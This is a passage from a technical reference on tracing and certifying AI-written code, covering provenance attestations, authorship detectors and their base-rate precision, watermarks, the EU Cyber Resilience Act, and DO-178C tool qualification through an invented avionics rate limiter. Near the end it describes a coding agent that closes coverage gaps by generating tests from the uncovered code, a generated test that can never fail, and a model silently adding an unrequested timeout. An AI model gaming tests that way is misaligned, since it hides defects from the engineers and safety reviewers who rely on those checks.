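Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* proposes copying the AI trailers from commits into the build attestation. Its script collects the `Assisted-by` trailers and stores them under `externalParameters`, the field for settings that the supplier passes to the build. The guide assumes the buyer's software will ignore the extra entry. But SLSA advises verifiers to reject unexpected entries in that field, so a buyer who follows this advice could refuse the whole delivery.

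The sample also omits `runDetails`, a section that SLSA requires even at Level 1. It collects trailers only from commits that are not yet on the main branch, so if the supplier builds its release from the main branch, as most do, the signed list is empty. A reader could easily take the empty list as evidence that no AI was involved.

A separate statement about the commit avoids these problems, because nobody has to alter the build attestation. SLSA suggests inventing a new type of predicate if no existing one fits, and some small projects have done so for AI authorship:

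- Pedigree's *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft unrelated to the CycloneDX field of the same name, labels each commit `human`, `ai-assisted` or `ai-autonomous`. It also records the model, the approver, a hash of the prompt and the human share of the work. For the squashed rate limiter, that share would be 0.25 if the team counts lines, but the number does not identify the engineer's 10 lines.
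- Patchwork writes a statement about an agent's session for each commit and attaches it as a Git note. The feature is off by default in version 0.6.9 while the format settles.
- agentdiff signs line-level records in the Agent Trace format. Each record has its own identifier, so it survives a squash or rebase, although someone still has to connect it to the new commit.

agentdiff also records a "trust" score from 0 to 100, which can come from the agent itself. An auditor should ignore it.

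A less ambitious proposal would have open-source projects declare their use of agents as `none`, `partial` or `primary` in Security Insights, a format for describing their own security practices. This declaration would help a supplier choose between libraries, but not find the agent-written functions within them. According to the proposal, the information does not belong in an SBOM, which covers dependencies, or directly in SLSA, which covers builds.

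### The chain for the rate limiter

Suppose the supplier has written a new attribution record for the squash commit and some months later builds release 4.2. Five items, linked by invented hashes, connect the program to the lines:

| Item | Refers to | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution record, hash `d27a…` | Squash commit `b81e…` | Nobody |
| Authorship statement | Squash commit `b81e…` and record `d27a…` | Supplier's merge server |
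| Release commit `6c05…` | Earlier commits, including `b81e…` | Nobody |
| Build attestation | Program `91f3…` and commit `6c05…` | Build platform |
| SBOM | Program `91f3…` and commit `6c05…` | Supplier |

The release commit needs no signature of its own here because the build attestation signs its hash, `6c05…`. Each commit's hash depends partly on the hashes of the commits before it, so `6c05…` also fixes the entire history behind the release.

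An auditor with access to the supplier's repository can start from the delivered file and work backwards:

1. Compute the program's SHA-256 hash and compare it with the SBOM. Both should be `91f3…`.
2. Check the signature on the build attestation against the key of the expected platform, and confirm that the subject is `91f3…`. The attestation gives `6c05…` as the source.
3. Run `git blame -n` on `actuator_rate.c` at that commit. Suppose line 155 now contains the speed limit. Blame traces it to line 130 of squash commit `b81e…`.
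4. Find the authorship statement for `b81e…` and check its signature. Compute the attribution record's hash and confirm that it is `d27a…`.
5. Look up line 130 in the record. It is in the range 121 to 140, which the record attributes to the model.

If someone later edits the record to attribute all 40 lines to the engineer, its hash will no longer be `d27a…` and step 4 will fail. If someone changes the C code, the commit hash changes and the existing statement does not cover the new code. The chain cannot show that a record was already false when the server signed it.

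It also does not prove that the function is in the program, because a build can include a source file and still leave out a function that nothing calls. The supplier can show whether the function is there by keeping the linker map, which lists the functions in the finished program and their addresses. A SLSA build attestation can refer to such files by hash in its `byproducts` field.

Git's 40-character hashes are another weak point for a record that has to last 30 years, because they use SHA-1, and researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. SLSA's source summaries can include other hashes next to the commit's, so the supplier should add a SHA-256 hash of the complete source archive.

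### When the supplier delivers only a binary

Most buyers cannot get past step 2, because they have no access to the repository. The compiler has discarded the comments and formatting, and the program contains no marker for model-written code. The buyer can still check a fair amount:

| Question | What the buyer can do | What still depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier released? | Compare hashes and check signatures | That the supplier protected its keys |
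| Which commit did it come from? | Read the build attestation | The platform's isolation |
| Does it contain unlisted components? | Scan the program and compare with the SBOM | The scanner's ability to recognize them |
| Did a model write any of it? | Ask for a signed statement | Whoever signed it |

The buyer can make an SBOM from the program itself, which CISA calls an "after build" SBOM, and may find a library the supplier forgot to list. The buyer will not find the rate limiter this way, because scanners look for known components.

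A supplier that does not want to reveal its build process can use an SLSA verification summary. A verifier examines the full evidence and signs a short statement that the program passed a particular policy. The buyer checks that the signature belongs to a verifier it already trusts, that the hash matches the delivered file, that the address matches the expected one, and that the result is `PASSED` at the agreed level.

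The list of levels can also include custom values, as long as they do not start with `SLSA_`. A buyer and a supplier could agree on `AI_RECORD_COMPLETE`, for example, and define it as "every line changed since January 2026 has an attribution record that the verifier has sampled". The buyer would then get some assurance about attribution without seeing any code. If the supplier is its own verifier, the summary is only a signed promise, and SLSA warns that a summary offers no protection against a compromised verifier. The assurance would be much stronger if the verifier were an independent assessor with access to the repository.

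CISA's rule that an SBOM author should state whether a missing item is unknown or withheld is also worth adopting for model-written code. A supplier that answers "withheld" has a record that an assessor could inspect, while "unknown" means that nobody can trace the function through the supplier's records.

### Laws that require SBOMs

CISA's minimum elements are non-binding guidance. CISA also points to technical guidelines from Germany, India and Japan. The broadest legal duty CISA mentions is in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of "products with digital elements" to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. US law requires SBOMs for certain medical devices, and military buyers have their own rules.

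The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, entered into force on December 10, 2024, and applies in stages. Its rules for the bodies that assess products have applied since June 11, 2026, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026. The remaining duties, including the SBOM requirement, apply from December 11, 2027. These dates are from the original text, so a supplier should check the current consolidated version for amendments before planning around them.

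The adopted text excludes much of the software that this reference covers:

- Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics under the EU's own regulations for them are outside the act.
- So are products certified under the EU's aviation safety regulation. Certification is what counts, so an uncertified ground tool from the same supplier could still be covered.
- Products developed or modified exclusively for defense or national security are exempt. A commercial product that an army also buys is not.

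The invented flight control system would be exempt from the act because it is part of a certified aircraft. An industrial valve controller with the same 40 lines would normally be covered, and so would a motor driver library that its maker sells separately on the general market. A medical device maker that buys the library could therefore receive a component that has an SBOM, even though the act does not apply to the device.

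The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the product uses directly. The manufacturer does not have to publish it. CISA's guidance also calls for indirect dependencies. Under either standard, a supplier can deliver a complete SBOM for the valve controller without disclosing that a model wrote the rate limiter, so a buyer who wants that information has to ask for the attribution record in the contract.

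## Detecting model-written code that nobody recorded

Suppose the squash merge in the invented example dropped the rate limiter's trailer and the supplier kept no attribution record. Only the C code, a commit message that the engineer may have edited, and perhaps the pull request would remain. A detector is a program that guesses from this evidence whether a model wrote the code. Some detectors score above 95% in published tests, but those scores are a poor guide to how often a detector is right when it flags a real commit.

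### What detectors measure

The simplest detectors need no training. They run a file through a language model and measure how predictable each token (a word or part of a word) is, on the assumption that models write more predictable code than people do. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tried six such methods on files that a model had written from a specification without seeing the human original. All six did slightly worse than chance.

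Other detectors learn from labeled examples. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small code model on machine-written files and another on human-written files. Their detector compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each token. If the machine-trained copy gives a token a probability of 60% and the human-trained copy gives it 30%, the token scores ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69, which is evidence that a machine wrote the file. A closing brace to which both copies give a high probability scores close to zero. The file's score is the average over all its tokens.

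At a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written files, this detector caught 79% of the files that models had written from scratch. It caught only 6% of the human-written files in which a model had rewritten some passages, and a version that scored blocks of eight lines caught 11%. These mixed files are harder to detect because the human code dilutes the average score, and because a model that can see the surrounding code copies its naming and layout. The rate limiter is closer to the mixed files, because the agent read the neighboring files before it wrote anything.

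Investigators can also ask a general-purpose model who wrote a program. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, found that GPT-5-mini did this fairly well, but a Llama model and two dedicated detectors labeled nearly every program machine-written. The detectors still scored 50% accuracy because half of the test programs were machine-written. Djire concludes that detectors stop working as code generators change. The test is weak evidence for this because it included only 18 human-written programs and its code generators were about as old as the two detectors. It does show that a detector can fail completely on programs from a different source.

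Detectors for commits and pull requests also use the text around the code. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that 97% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests open with a commit titled "Initial plan". The median commit message was 231 characters long for Claude Code and 35 for OpenAI's Codex.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a deliberate mark in the code, so finding it does not require guessing from style. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favors one half. The code reads normally, but anyone with the key can count how many of its tokens come from the favored half.

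If the model had 100 places where it could choose freely and took the half favored by the key 75 times, someone who did not know the key would match that by luck about once in 3.5 million tries. With only 12 free choices, the same proportion is 9 out of 12, which happens by luck about 7% of the time.

Code leaves a model fewer free choices than prose does, and *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that a watermark becomes unreliable when there are too few. Some of the methods that *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) reviews therefore skip predictable tokens or leave the language's syntax alone. Stronger watermarks are easier to detect but tend to make the code worse. Watermarks also work better in longer programs. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote longer programs than Llama 4 Maverick, which left room to repeat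 each bit of the watermark 2.9 times on average instead of 1.6, and its watermarks survived restructuring better.

The 40-line rate limiter would be a poor place for a watermark, because naming rules and MISRA C settle many of the coding choices in advance and the engineer rewrote a quarter of the code. According to *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025), deleting comments can also damage a watermark without changing what the program does. Compiling the code removes any part of the watermark carried by names, comments or layout.

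The advantage of a watermark is that its false-alarm rate can be calculated mathematically and depends much less on how a particular engineer writes. But it works only for tools whose makers add one, and a supplier that runs an open model on its own computers can leave it out. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the code.

### A test on 7.8 million commits

In October 2026 Horikawa and colleagues reported how well detectors work on real commits without signatures. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established, active public GitHub projects. They needed commits whose origin they knew, so they started with signed ones. They identified Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by account name and Claude Code by the co-author trailer, which gave them 169,761 agent commits from June 2025 to August 2026. They labeled a commit as human if it had no recognized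 AI signature and did not come from a bot.

Next they hid the signatures by deleting lines that contained attributions, generation notices, links to tools, or vendors' templates, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. The detector's input then roughly resembled an unsigned agent commit.

They also kept training and test projects separate. A detector trained on some of a project's commits can learn that the project, or one of its maintainers, uses agents heavily, and so score well on the project's other commits without recognizing agents in general. An auditor examining a new supplier would not have a detector trained on that supplier's commits.

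The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best detector, a simple classifier that weights the words and code tokens in each commit, reached 0.859. A second detector, which combined 32 measurements such as message length and number of changed files, reached 0.792.

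Agents wrote 5.9% of the test commits. At the threshold that worked best on separate validation data, the best detector found 49.7% of the agent commits (about 80,000 of 160,000) with a precision of 0.332. It also flagged about 160,000 human commits. These were only 6% of all human commits, but human commits were so much more common that two in three flags were wrong.

Using a stronger model did not solve the detection problem. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 examples, about the same as the detector with 32 measurements. The highest AUC on that sample was 0.852, but the detector that reached it would have a precision of only 0.169 at the actual share of commits written by agents.

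The true precision could be somewhat higher than 0.332, because some "human" commits are probably unsigned agent work. If 2% of them were, and the detector caught these at the same rate as signed agent commits, about 25,000 of its apparent false alarms would be correct and its precision would be 0.44. Horikawa and colleagues have not yet checked the high-scoring human commits by hand. They also point out that agents may write differently in commits whose authors hide the signature, which tests on signed commits can't measure.

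### Message length and change size

Most of the signal came from the commit message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. Agent commits were also larger, with a median of 60 changed lines for Claude Code compared with 21 for people. A detector that used only the numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the detector that used all 32 measurements.

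Horikawa and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first removed the commit message, and the second detector's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. The best detector reached 0.716 on the code change alone. They then compared each agent commit with a human commit of similar size from the same project, language and month. For Claude Code, the second detector's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, and the best detector's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. On only the code in these matched pairs, the best detector reached 0.533, which is close to chance.

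Agents write long commit messages because of how people use them. A person often makes a small fix and types a short note, while an agent completes a whole task and then summarizes it at length. The code itself has to fit the project, so it looks much like the code around it. Any team can remove the main signal by adding one sentence to its instruction file asking for short commit messages, and might do so just to keep the history readable.

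Human commit messages also grew longer between 2020 and 2026, and human changes grew larger. A detector trained to tell agent commits from human commits of 2023 and 2024 scored 0.841, while the same kind of detector trained with current human commits scored 0.792. Testing a detector against old human code therefore makes it look better than it is.

### New agents and later months

A detector in use will have to classify code from agents that were not in its training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left out Claude Code and every project that used it, the AUC of the word-based detector fell to 0.524. The detector with 32 measurements reached 0.702, but at the threshold that suited the known agents it flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Leaving out Copilot gave similar AUCs of 0.630 and 0.706. The second detector did better on Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, with AUCs of 0.893 or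 more, but these agents contributed only 1,548 commits together. They may also have been easy to recognize because the detector had been trained on Claude Code's long messages.

Detector performance also changed over time, but did not decline steadily. A detector last trained in June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The likely cause is a change in how Copilot's work was merged. The share of its messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% to 8.8% between February and April 2026 and later recovered. For Claude Code, the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.733 to 0.631 over 13 months without retraining, but reached 0.801 with training data up to July 2026. A detector bought a year ago and never updated may therefore miss far more than its original test suggested.

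### Base rates

A low precision does not mean that a detector ignores the evidence. It depends heavily on how common model-written code is. Take an invented detector that catches 80% of model-written commits and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and run it on 10,000 commits:

| Model-written share | Model-written commits | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
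| 5.9% | 590 | 472 | 941 | 33% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds that a model wrote the commit by 8 (80% / 10%). At a 5.9% share, the odds start at about 1 to 16, so a flag raises them to 1 to 2.

For 90% precision at that share, the detector could flag at most about 0.6% of human commits while still catching 80% of model-written ones. At a 1% share, the limit would be 0.09%.

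An auditor rarely knows in advance what share of commits is AI-authored, and the share varies widely between repositories. Leith counted AI-authored commits in the 205 repositories of a public dataset called SWE-chat. In 57% of the repositories there were none, and in one they made up 55.6% of all commits. The hypothetical detector's precision would be about 91% in that repository and zero in every repository with no AI-authored commits, however high the flagged commits scored.

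### Why other studies report higher scores

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) reports an F1 of 97.2% for a classifier that identifies which of five agents wrote a pull request. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and is high only if both are. All 33,580 pull requests came from agents, so the classifier never had to recognize human work. Codex wrote 65% of them, so always answering "Codex" would have been right about two times in three. The classifier recognized 57% of the 458 that Claude Code wrote.

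Ghaleb had also left the signatures in. The most important measurement was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and AgenTag, the August 2026 follow-up, showed that trailers distort it. 55% of Copilot's messages had several lines with trailers included, compared with only 2% without them.

Removing all signatures had little effect overall, and the follow-up still identified the agent with an F1 of 95.7%. For Claude Code, however, a text-only version scored 0.72 with the signatures and 0.45 without them. The dataset had identified Claude Code's pull requests by their trailers, so the higher score partly measured whether the classifier could find a trailer.

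AgenTag also distinguished agents from people, with an F1 of 0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of each. Its F1 was 0.81 when it used only the pull request's text and was tested on projects it had not been trained on.

| Study | Question | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaleb, January 2026 | Which agent wrote this pull request? | Agents only | F1 97.2% |
| Ghaleb, August 2026 | Which agent, with signatures removed? | Agents only | F1 95.7% |
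| Ghaleb, August 2026 | Agent or person? | Half agents, half people | F1 89% |
| Horikawa and colleagues, October 2026 | Agent or person, for one commit? | 5.9% agents | Precision 33.2% |

Class balance can explain most of the difference between the last two rows. Suppose an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced test means the detector catches 89% of agents' work and wrongly flags 11% of people's. If agents' work made up 5.9% of the total, precision would be 0.0525 / (0.0525 + 0.1035) = 34%, almost exactly what Horikawa and colleagues measured. If the detector caught 81% and wrongly flagged 19%, precision would be 21%. The comparison is rough because one study classified pull requests and the other single commits.

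The choice of measure can also make a detector look better than it is. Horikawa and colleagues' best detector scored 0.919 on an average F1 weighted by class size, even though two in three of its flags were wrong. Anyone buying a detector should ask the vendor for its precision at a stated share of model-written code, measured on projects that were not in its training data.

### Embedded C, Ada and controller languages

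There appears to be no published test of a detector on Ada, on C that follows MISRA rules, or on Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers. The closest studies each lack something:

- *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) covers 32,000 C programs and identifies which of eight models wrote each one, with up to 95.4% accuracy. All of the programs are model-written.
- *Trace2ST* (2026) has Claude agents write Structured Text and publishes the programs, but does not try to detect them. They could form half of a detection test if someone collected human programs for the same tasks.
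- Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, collected two million samples in nine languages, including C and C++ but not Ada or Structured Text. In one task the detectors trained on Python, Java and C++ and then had to classify languages they had not seen, including C. Orel and colleagues judge current performance to be "far below practical usability".

The third study also removed automatically generated files from its data. Many embedded products contain C code that a conventional code generator, not a language model, produced from a design diagram. A detector trained without such code could easily flag it as model-written.

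Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 1,721 ordinary C files from repositories created before 2022, so nearly every flag was a false alarm. The version that averages over the whole file flagged 0.41% of them, while the version that scores 16-line blocks flagged 2.21%, four times its rate for all languages combined. The 16-line version flagged 4.31% of Dart files and no Rust or Kotlin files, so there is no good way to guess its rate for Ada.

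Strict coding standards will probably make detection harder. Across all tests, Xu and colleagues' detector caught 47% of AI-involved files at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 21% without the comments and 6% when it scored only code tokens. Many safety-critical projects prescribe what a comment above a function must contain, so comments written by people and models will look similar. A commit template with a requirement number and a short summary would remove most of the difference in length between people's and models' commit messages, and formal change control keeps changes small whether a person or a model makes them.

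Pointer checks might remain one difference between human and model-written code. The engineers at AUMOVIO left out checks that models tend to add, so a detector trained on one company's own code might learn to look for those checks. It would also flag code by careful engineers who write the same checks.

Finding individual model-written lines is harder still. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) had models replace parts of human-written Python files and found that the better of two detectors reached an F1 of 0.56 on single lines. Xu and colleagues later reached 0.625 on the same files, but with an AUC of 0.589, not far above chance. Their line detector also wrongly flagged 17% of lines in old human code. At that rate, it would flag about 35,000 lines in a 200,000-line system written entirely by people. The agent's 30 surviving lines in the rate limiter would be hard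 to find among that many false flags.

### Using a detector score

A detector's score helps a reviewer decide where to look first. When Horikawa and colleagues took the 1% of commits with the highest scores, 32% were agent commits, compared with the 6% expected in a random sample. A reviewer would then look for evidence that a detector cannot supply, such as a session log, an instruction file from the same month, or the engineer's own account.

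The absence of a flag is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Among the commits that the best detector did not flag, 3.3% came from agents, compared with 5.9% of all commits. A team that gave unflagged code a lighter review would give that lighter review to half of the agents' commits.

A supplier that wants to use a detector should first run it on its own code from before June 2021, the inventory's cutoff for model-written code. Anything flagged there is almost certainly a false alarm, so the test shows how the detector handles the company's templates, languages and generated files. The false-alarm rate on new human-written code may be higher, because people's commits have changed since then. If the detector flags recent commits about as often as old ones, the result is no evidence of model-written code. If it flags many more, the supplier has reason to ask questions, but it needs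 a sampling plan to estimate how much of the code is model-written.

The attribution record should not present a detector's score as a fact about a line. If the supplier records the score at all, it belongs under `unknown`, with the detector's name, version and threshold. A score is also too weak to support an accusation. If an engineer denies using an agent and the only evidence is a flag that is wrong two times in three, the engineer is probably telling the truth.

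## Certifying avionics that contain model-written code

DO-178C has no objective on who or what wrote a function, so model-written code can enter a certified aircraft under the existing rules. However, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes.

That leaves a supplier two routes. It can treat the model as an unqualified drafting aid and put the output through every check the software level requires. Or it can claim credit for the model, skipping or shortening some checks because a tool did the work, but then it has to qualify the model under DO-330, DO-178C's companion standard on tool qualification. EASA accepts both standards as a means of compliance, and its guidance matches the FAA's as far as practicable.

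### The model as a drafting aid

Certified aircraft already contain code produced by unqualified tools, because applicants rarely qualify their compilers. They test the compiled program instead, and at Level A they also examine any machine code that does not trace back to the source.

Code generators can take the same route. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) presents a case study of a drone system built to Level B objectives. Simulink Embedded Coder generated the code from design models. The team then ran static analysis and requirement-based tests on that code and measured statement and decision coverage, much as it would have for handwritten code.

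On this route, the agent's 30 lines of the invented rate limiter get the same treatment as the engineer's 10, and the supplier saves only drafting time. If writing code took 10% of the effort on a Level A project (an invented figure), a model that halved that work would save 5% of the total. Reviews and tests take far more effort, so suppliers have a reason to want credit for reviews and tests done by models too.

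Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, sets two conditions for using a model without qualifying it. Everything the model generated must be fully traceable, and there must be a record of whether someone has reviewed each item. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells software for this kind of tracking. But a team that has completed every check on the whole codebase has also completed them on the rate limiter, whether or not it has a list of model-written code.

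Tracking AI use is more useful for verification than for the code itself. Suppose a reviewer pastes the rate limiter into a chatbot, reads "no issues found", and signs the review checklist. Even if the code is entirely handwritten, the chatbot needed qualification under DO-178C, because it automated a verification activity and nobody verified its answer. An auditor could not tell from the signed checklist that a chatbot was used. A supplier whose AI policy covers only writing code will miss this case.

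### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts tools by what an error in the tool could do:

- Criterion 1 is for a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- Criterion 2 is for a tool that automates a check, could miss an error, and gives a result that the applicant also uses to justify dropping some other work. An example is an analyzer that shows that no calculation can overflow, after which the team leaves out its overflow tests.
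- Criterion 3 is for a tool that could miss an error in the check it automates, with no further saving. A program that checks MISRA rules in place of a human reviewer belongs here.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and excuses other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
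|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The older DO-178B had only "development" and "verification" tools. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant can keep a verification tool that it qualified under DO-178B if the tool now needs only TQL-5. If the applicant also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other work at Level A or B, the tool needs TQL-4 under the extra criterion, and the applicant has to qualify it again under DO-330.

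At TQL-5, the applicant must show that the tool does what the project needs in the project's environment, but doesn't need evidence of how the vendor developed it. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, DO-330 also requires evidence about the tool's development. The requirements at TQL-1 resemble those for Level A flight software: detailed requirements, a design that traces to them, independent reviews, and tests that exercise the tool's code as thoroughly as Level A tests exercise flight code.

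TQL-1 is required because qualification has to give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. If a supplier lets a generator write the rate limiter at Level A and skips the source-code reviews, only the quality of the generator protects against errors that the reviews would have caught and the tests would miss. A flaw in the generator is also worse than one programmer's slip, because it can recur in every function that triggers it. At Level D, where a failure would only slightly reduce safety margins, the same generator needs TQL-4.

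### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Some code generators do meet the highest level. The best known in avionics is probably KCG, which turns designs in the SCADE modeling language into C. Its vendor supplies the evidence that applicants need for Level A. A language model differs from such a tool at nearly every point that DO-330 examines:

| | Qualified code generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
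| Input | A design in a language with a fixed meaning | A prompt, plus whatever files the agent reads |
| Correct output | Defined for each element of the design | Many acceptable programs, and no list of them |
| Inside the tool | Source code that traces to the tool's requirements | Weights that trace to nothing |
| Version | Fixed for the project | Often the vendor's choice |

In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) objects instead that AI results are probabilistic and do not really fit the determinism that qualification expects. Charrier concluded that a human has to stay in the loop until someone updates the qualification standard. Charrier, an engineer at Wind River, which makes operating systems for embedded devices, made this argument at a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

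The strength of this objection depends on which standard applies. DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In Order 8110.49, the FAA later read this less strictly, accepting tools whose output varies if the applicant could show that every variation was correct, but it kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final executable program. DO-178C dropped the sentence about deterministic tools, and DO-330 does not appear to ban nondeterministic tools outright. DO-330 requires the applicant to state in the tool's written requirements what the tool will produce, and then show that it does.

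Making the model deterministic would therefore not be enough. The aviation publication The Air Current notes in its glossary of AI certification terms that a "frozen" machine learning model on suitable hardware may be deterministic. A supplier could run an open model on its own computers, fix the weights and always take the most likely token. The same prompt would then always produce the same C code, but that code could be wrong. The supplier would still have no requirement defining correct output for an arbitrary prompt, and no way to trace the model's weights to one.

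A large test could not replace that reasoning, because DO-330 does not accept such statistics in place of development evidence at TQL-1. The sample would also need to be very large. Suppose a vendor had its model write 1,000 functions of about 40 lines and careful checking found no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate is then below about 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. The 200,000-line system would contain 5,000 functions of that size, so the result is consistent with as many as 15 faulty ones. To bring that down to one, the vendor would need about 15,000 error-free functions, written from prompts that resemble the supplier's, and would have to repeat the test for each new model.

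Seres accordingly describes DO-330 qualification as "currently not feasible for LLMs". That seems right for a model that writes Level A code nobody reviews, but less clearly so for a narrow checking task, because TQL-5 requires nothing from the vendor's development process. A team might use a fixed model to check that every function header cites a requirement number. The team would still have to define the task precisely and measure how often the model misses a fault. For most tasks that easy to define, an ordinary script would do the job and be easier to justify.

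### The rate limiter at Level A

Suppose a runaway actuator could cause the loss of the aircraft, so the rate limiter is Level A, and the supplier takes the drafting-aid route. DO-178C has six objectives for the source code itself. Three of them require independence at this level:

| Objective | Independent at Level A? | What it involves for the rate limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the low-level requirements | Yes | Compare the code with the requirement for the maximum speed |
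| Complies with the software architecture | Yes | Check which data it reads and what may call it |
| Is verifiable | No | Make sure that tests can reach and observe every path |
| Conforms to coding standards | No | Run the MISRA checker |
| Traces to the low-level requirements | No | Find the requirement behind each piece of code |
| Is accurate and consistent | Yes | Look for overflow, uninitialized variables and excessive running time |

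The MISRA checker is itself a TQL-5 tool if nobody repeats its work by hand.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency signed in July 2024, includes the principle of treating AI as an algorithm or computer and keeping responsibility with people, because language that treats AI as a person blurs who is responsible. On that view, the agent is a tool, the engineer who prompted it is the developer of all 40 lines, and a colleague has to do the independent review. DO-178C's independence rule is worded in terms of people, although a tool may replace the human check. Read literally, it could let the engineer count as the independent reviewer of the 30 lines the agent developed, but the Roadmap's principle weighs against that reading. A second model cannot do the independent review either, unless the supplier qualifies it or a person checks its findings.

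The requirement-based tests come next, and they have to cover both normal and abnormal inputs. For the rate limiter, the normal tests would request a 10-degree move in each direction and check that the output changes by 0.5 degrees per cycle, then request a 0.2-degree move and check that it goes through unchanged. Robustness tests would supply a command outside the actuator's range, or a value that isn't a number. DO-178C also requires evidence that the program is compatible with the target computer, so some tests have to run on the flight hardware or very similar hardware.

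Level A also requires different people to write the code and the tests for a low-level requirement, and someone other than the test author to review the test procedures. An engineer who runs the agent and one colleague can formally meet these requirements if the colleague reviews the code and writes the tests, and the engineer reviews the tests. DO-178C has no rule against both of them using the same model, so the code and tests may contain the same misreading even though different people are responsible for them.

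Seres gives an example of a generated test that would pass a careless review. It tests a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature, but it gets the expected value by calling that same function, so it can never fail. The test would still count toward coverage, which is why Level A requires an independent check that the test procedures are correct.

### A timeout nobody asked for

The last major step is structural coverage, a measurement of how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercised. It can also expose behavior that no requirement asked for. In the invented example, a second low-level requirement tells the function to hold the actuator still if a command is marked invalid. The agent wrote this line to implement it:

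`if (!cmd_valid || age_ms >= 100)`

The first condition comes from the requirement. The second is a timeout that the model added, which holds the actuator still when the latest command is at least 100 milliseconds old, even if the command is valid. Code like this is common in embedded software, so a reviewer might approve it out of habit. The traceability table won't reveal the timeout if it links whole functions to requirements, because the rate limiter does trace to two of them.

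The team's requirement-based tests include a valid command and an invalid one, both recent. Level A coverage needs a third case:

| Test | Command valid? | 100 ms old or more? | Actuator held? | Does a requirement call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Tests 1 and 2 run every statement and take the decision both ways, so they would meet the coverage rules for Levels C and B. Level A also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Only comparing tests 1 and 3 shows this for the timeout, so a coverage report without test 3 flags the line.

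Under DO-178C, a coverage gap may mean that the tests are incomplete, the requirements are inadequate, the code is extraneous, or the team deliberately deactivated it. A coding agent told to reach 100% coverage can hide which explanation applies by generating a test from the uncovered line itself. The test passes and the gap disappears, but nobody has decided whether the aircraft should behave this way. The team should therefore reject any test that does not trace to a requirement, even if it closes a coverage gap.

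To keep the timeout, the team has to write a derived requirement for it, such as "if the latest command is 100 milliseconds old or more, hold the actuator's position", and give the reason for it. In DO-178C, a derived requirement is one that comes from the software team's own work and either does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or specifies behavior beyond it. The timeout fits this definition because no existing requirement specifies how old a valid command may be.

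The team then has to pass the derived requirement to the people responsible for the system, including those who carry out the system safety assessment, because the software reviewer cannot settle it alone. Suppose the aircraft has a backup computer that sends a command only every 200 milliseconds. With the timeout in place, the actuator would move for the first 100 milliseconds after each command and then stop for the next 100, so a 10-degree movement that should take 0.4 seconds would take about 0.7. Whether that is dangerous depends on how the airplane handles, and the backup's slow command rate may appear only in the system documents. The aircraft manufacturer may be responsible for the safety assessment, in which case the supplier has to refer the question to its customer.

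The safety engineers might reject the timeout, and the team would then delete the condition and review and test the function again. They might accept it with a longer limit, in which case the team would write the requirement, change the code and add test 3 based on that requirement. Or they might decide that every actuator on the aircraft needs such a limit, which would make it a system requirement that the software implements.

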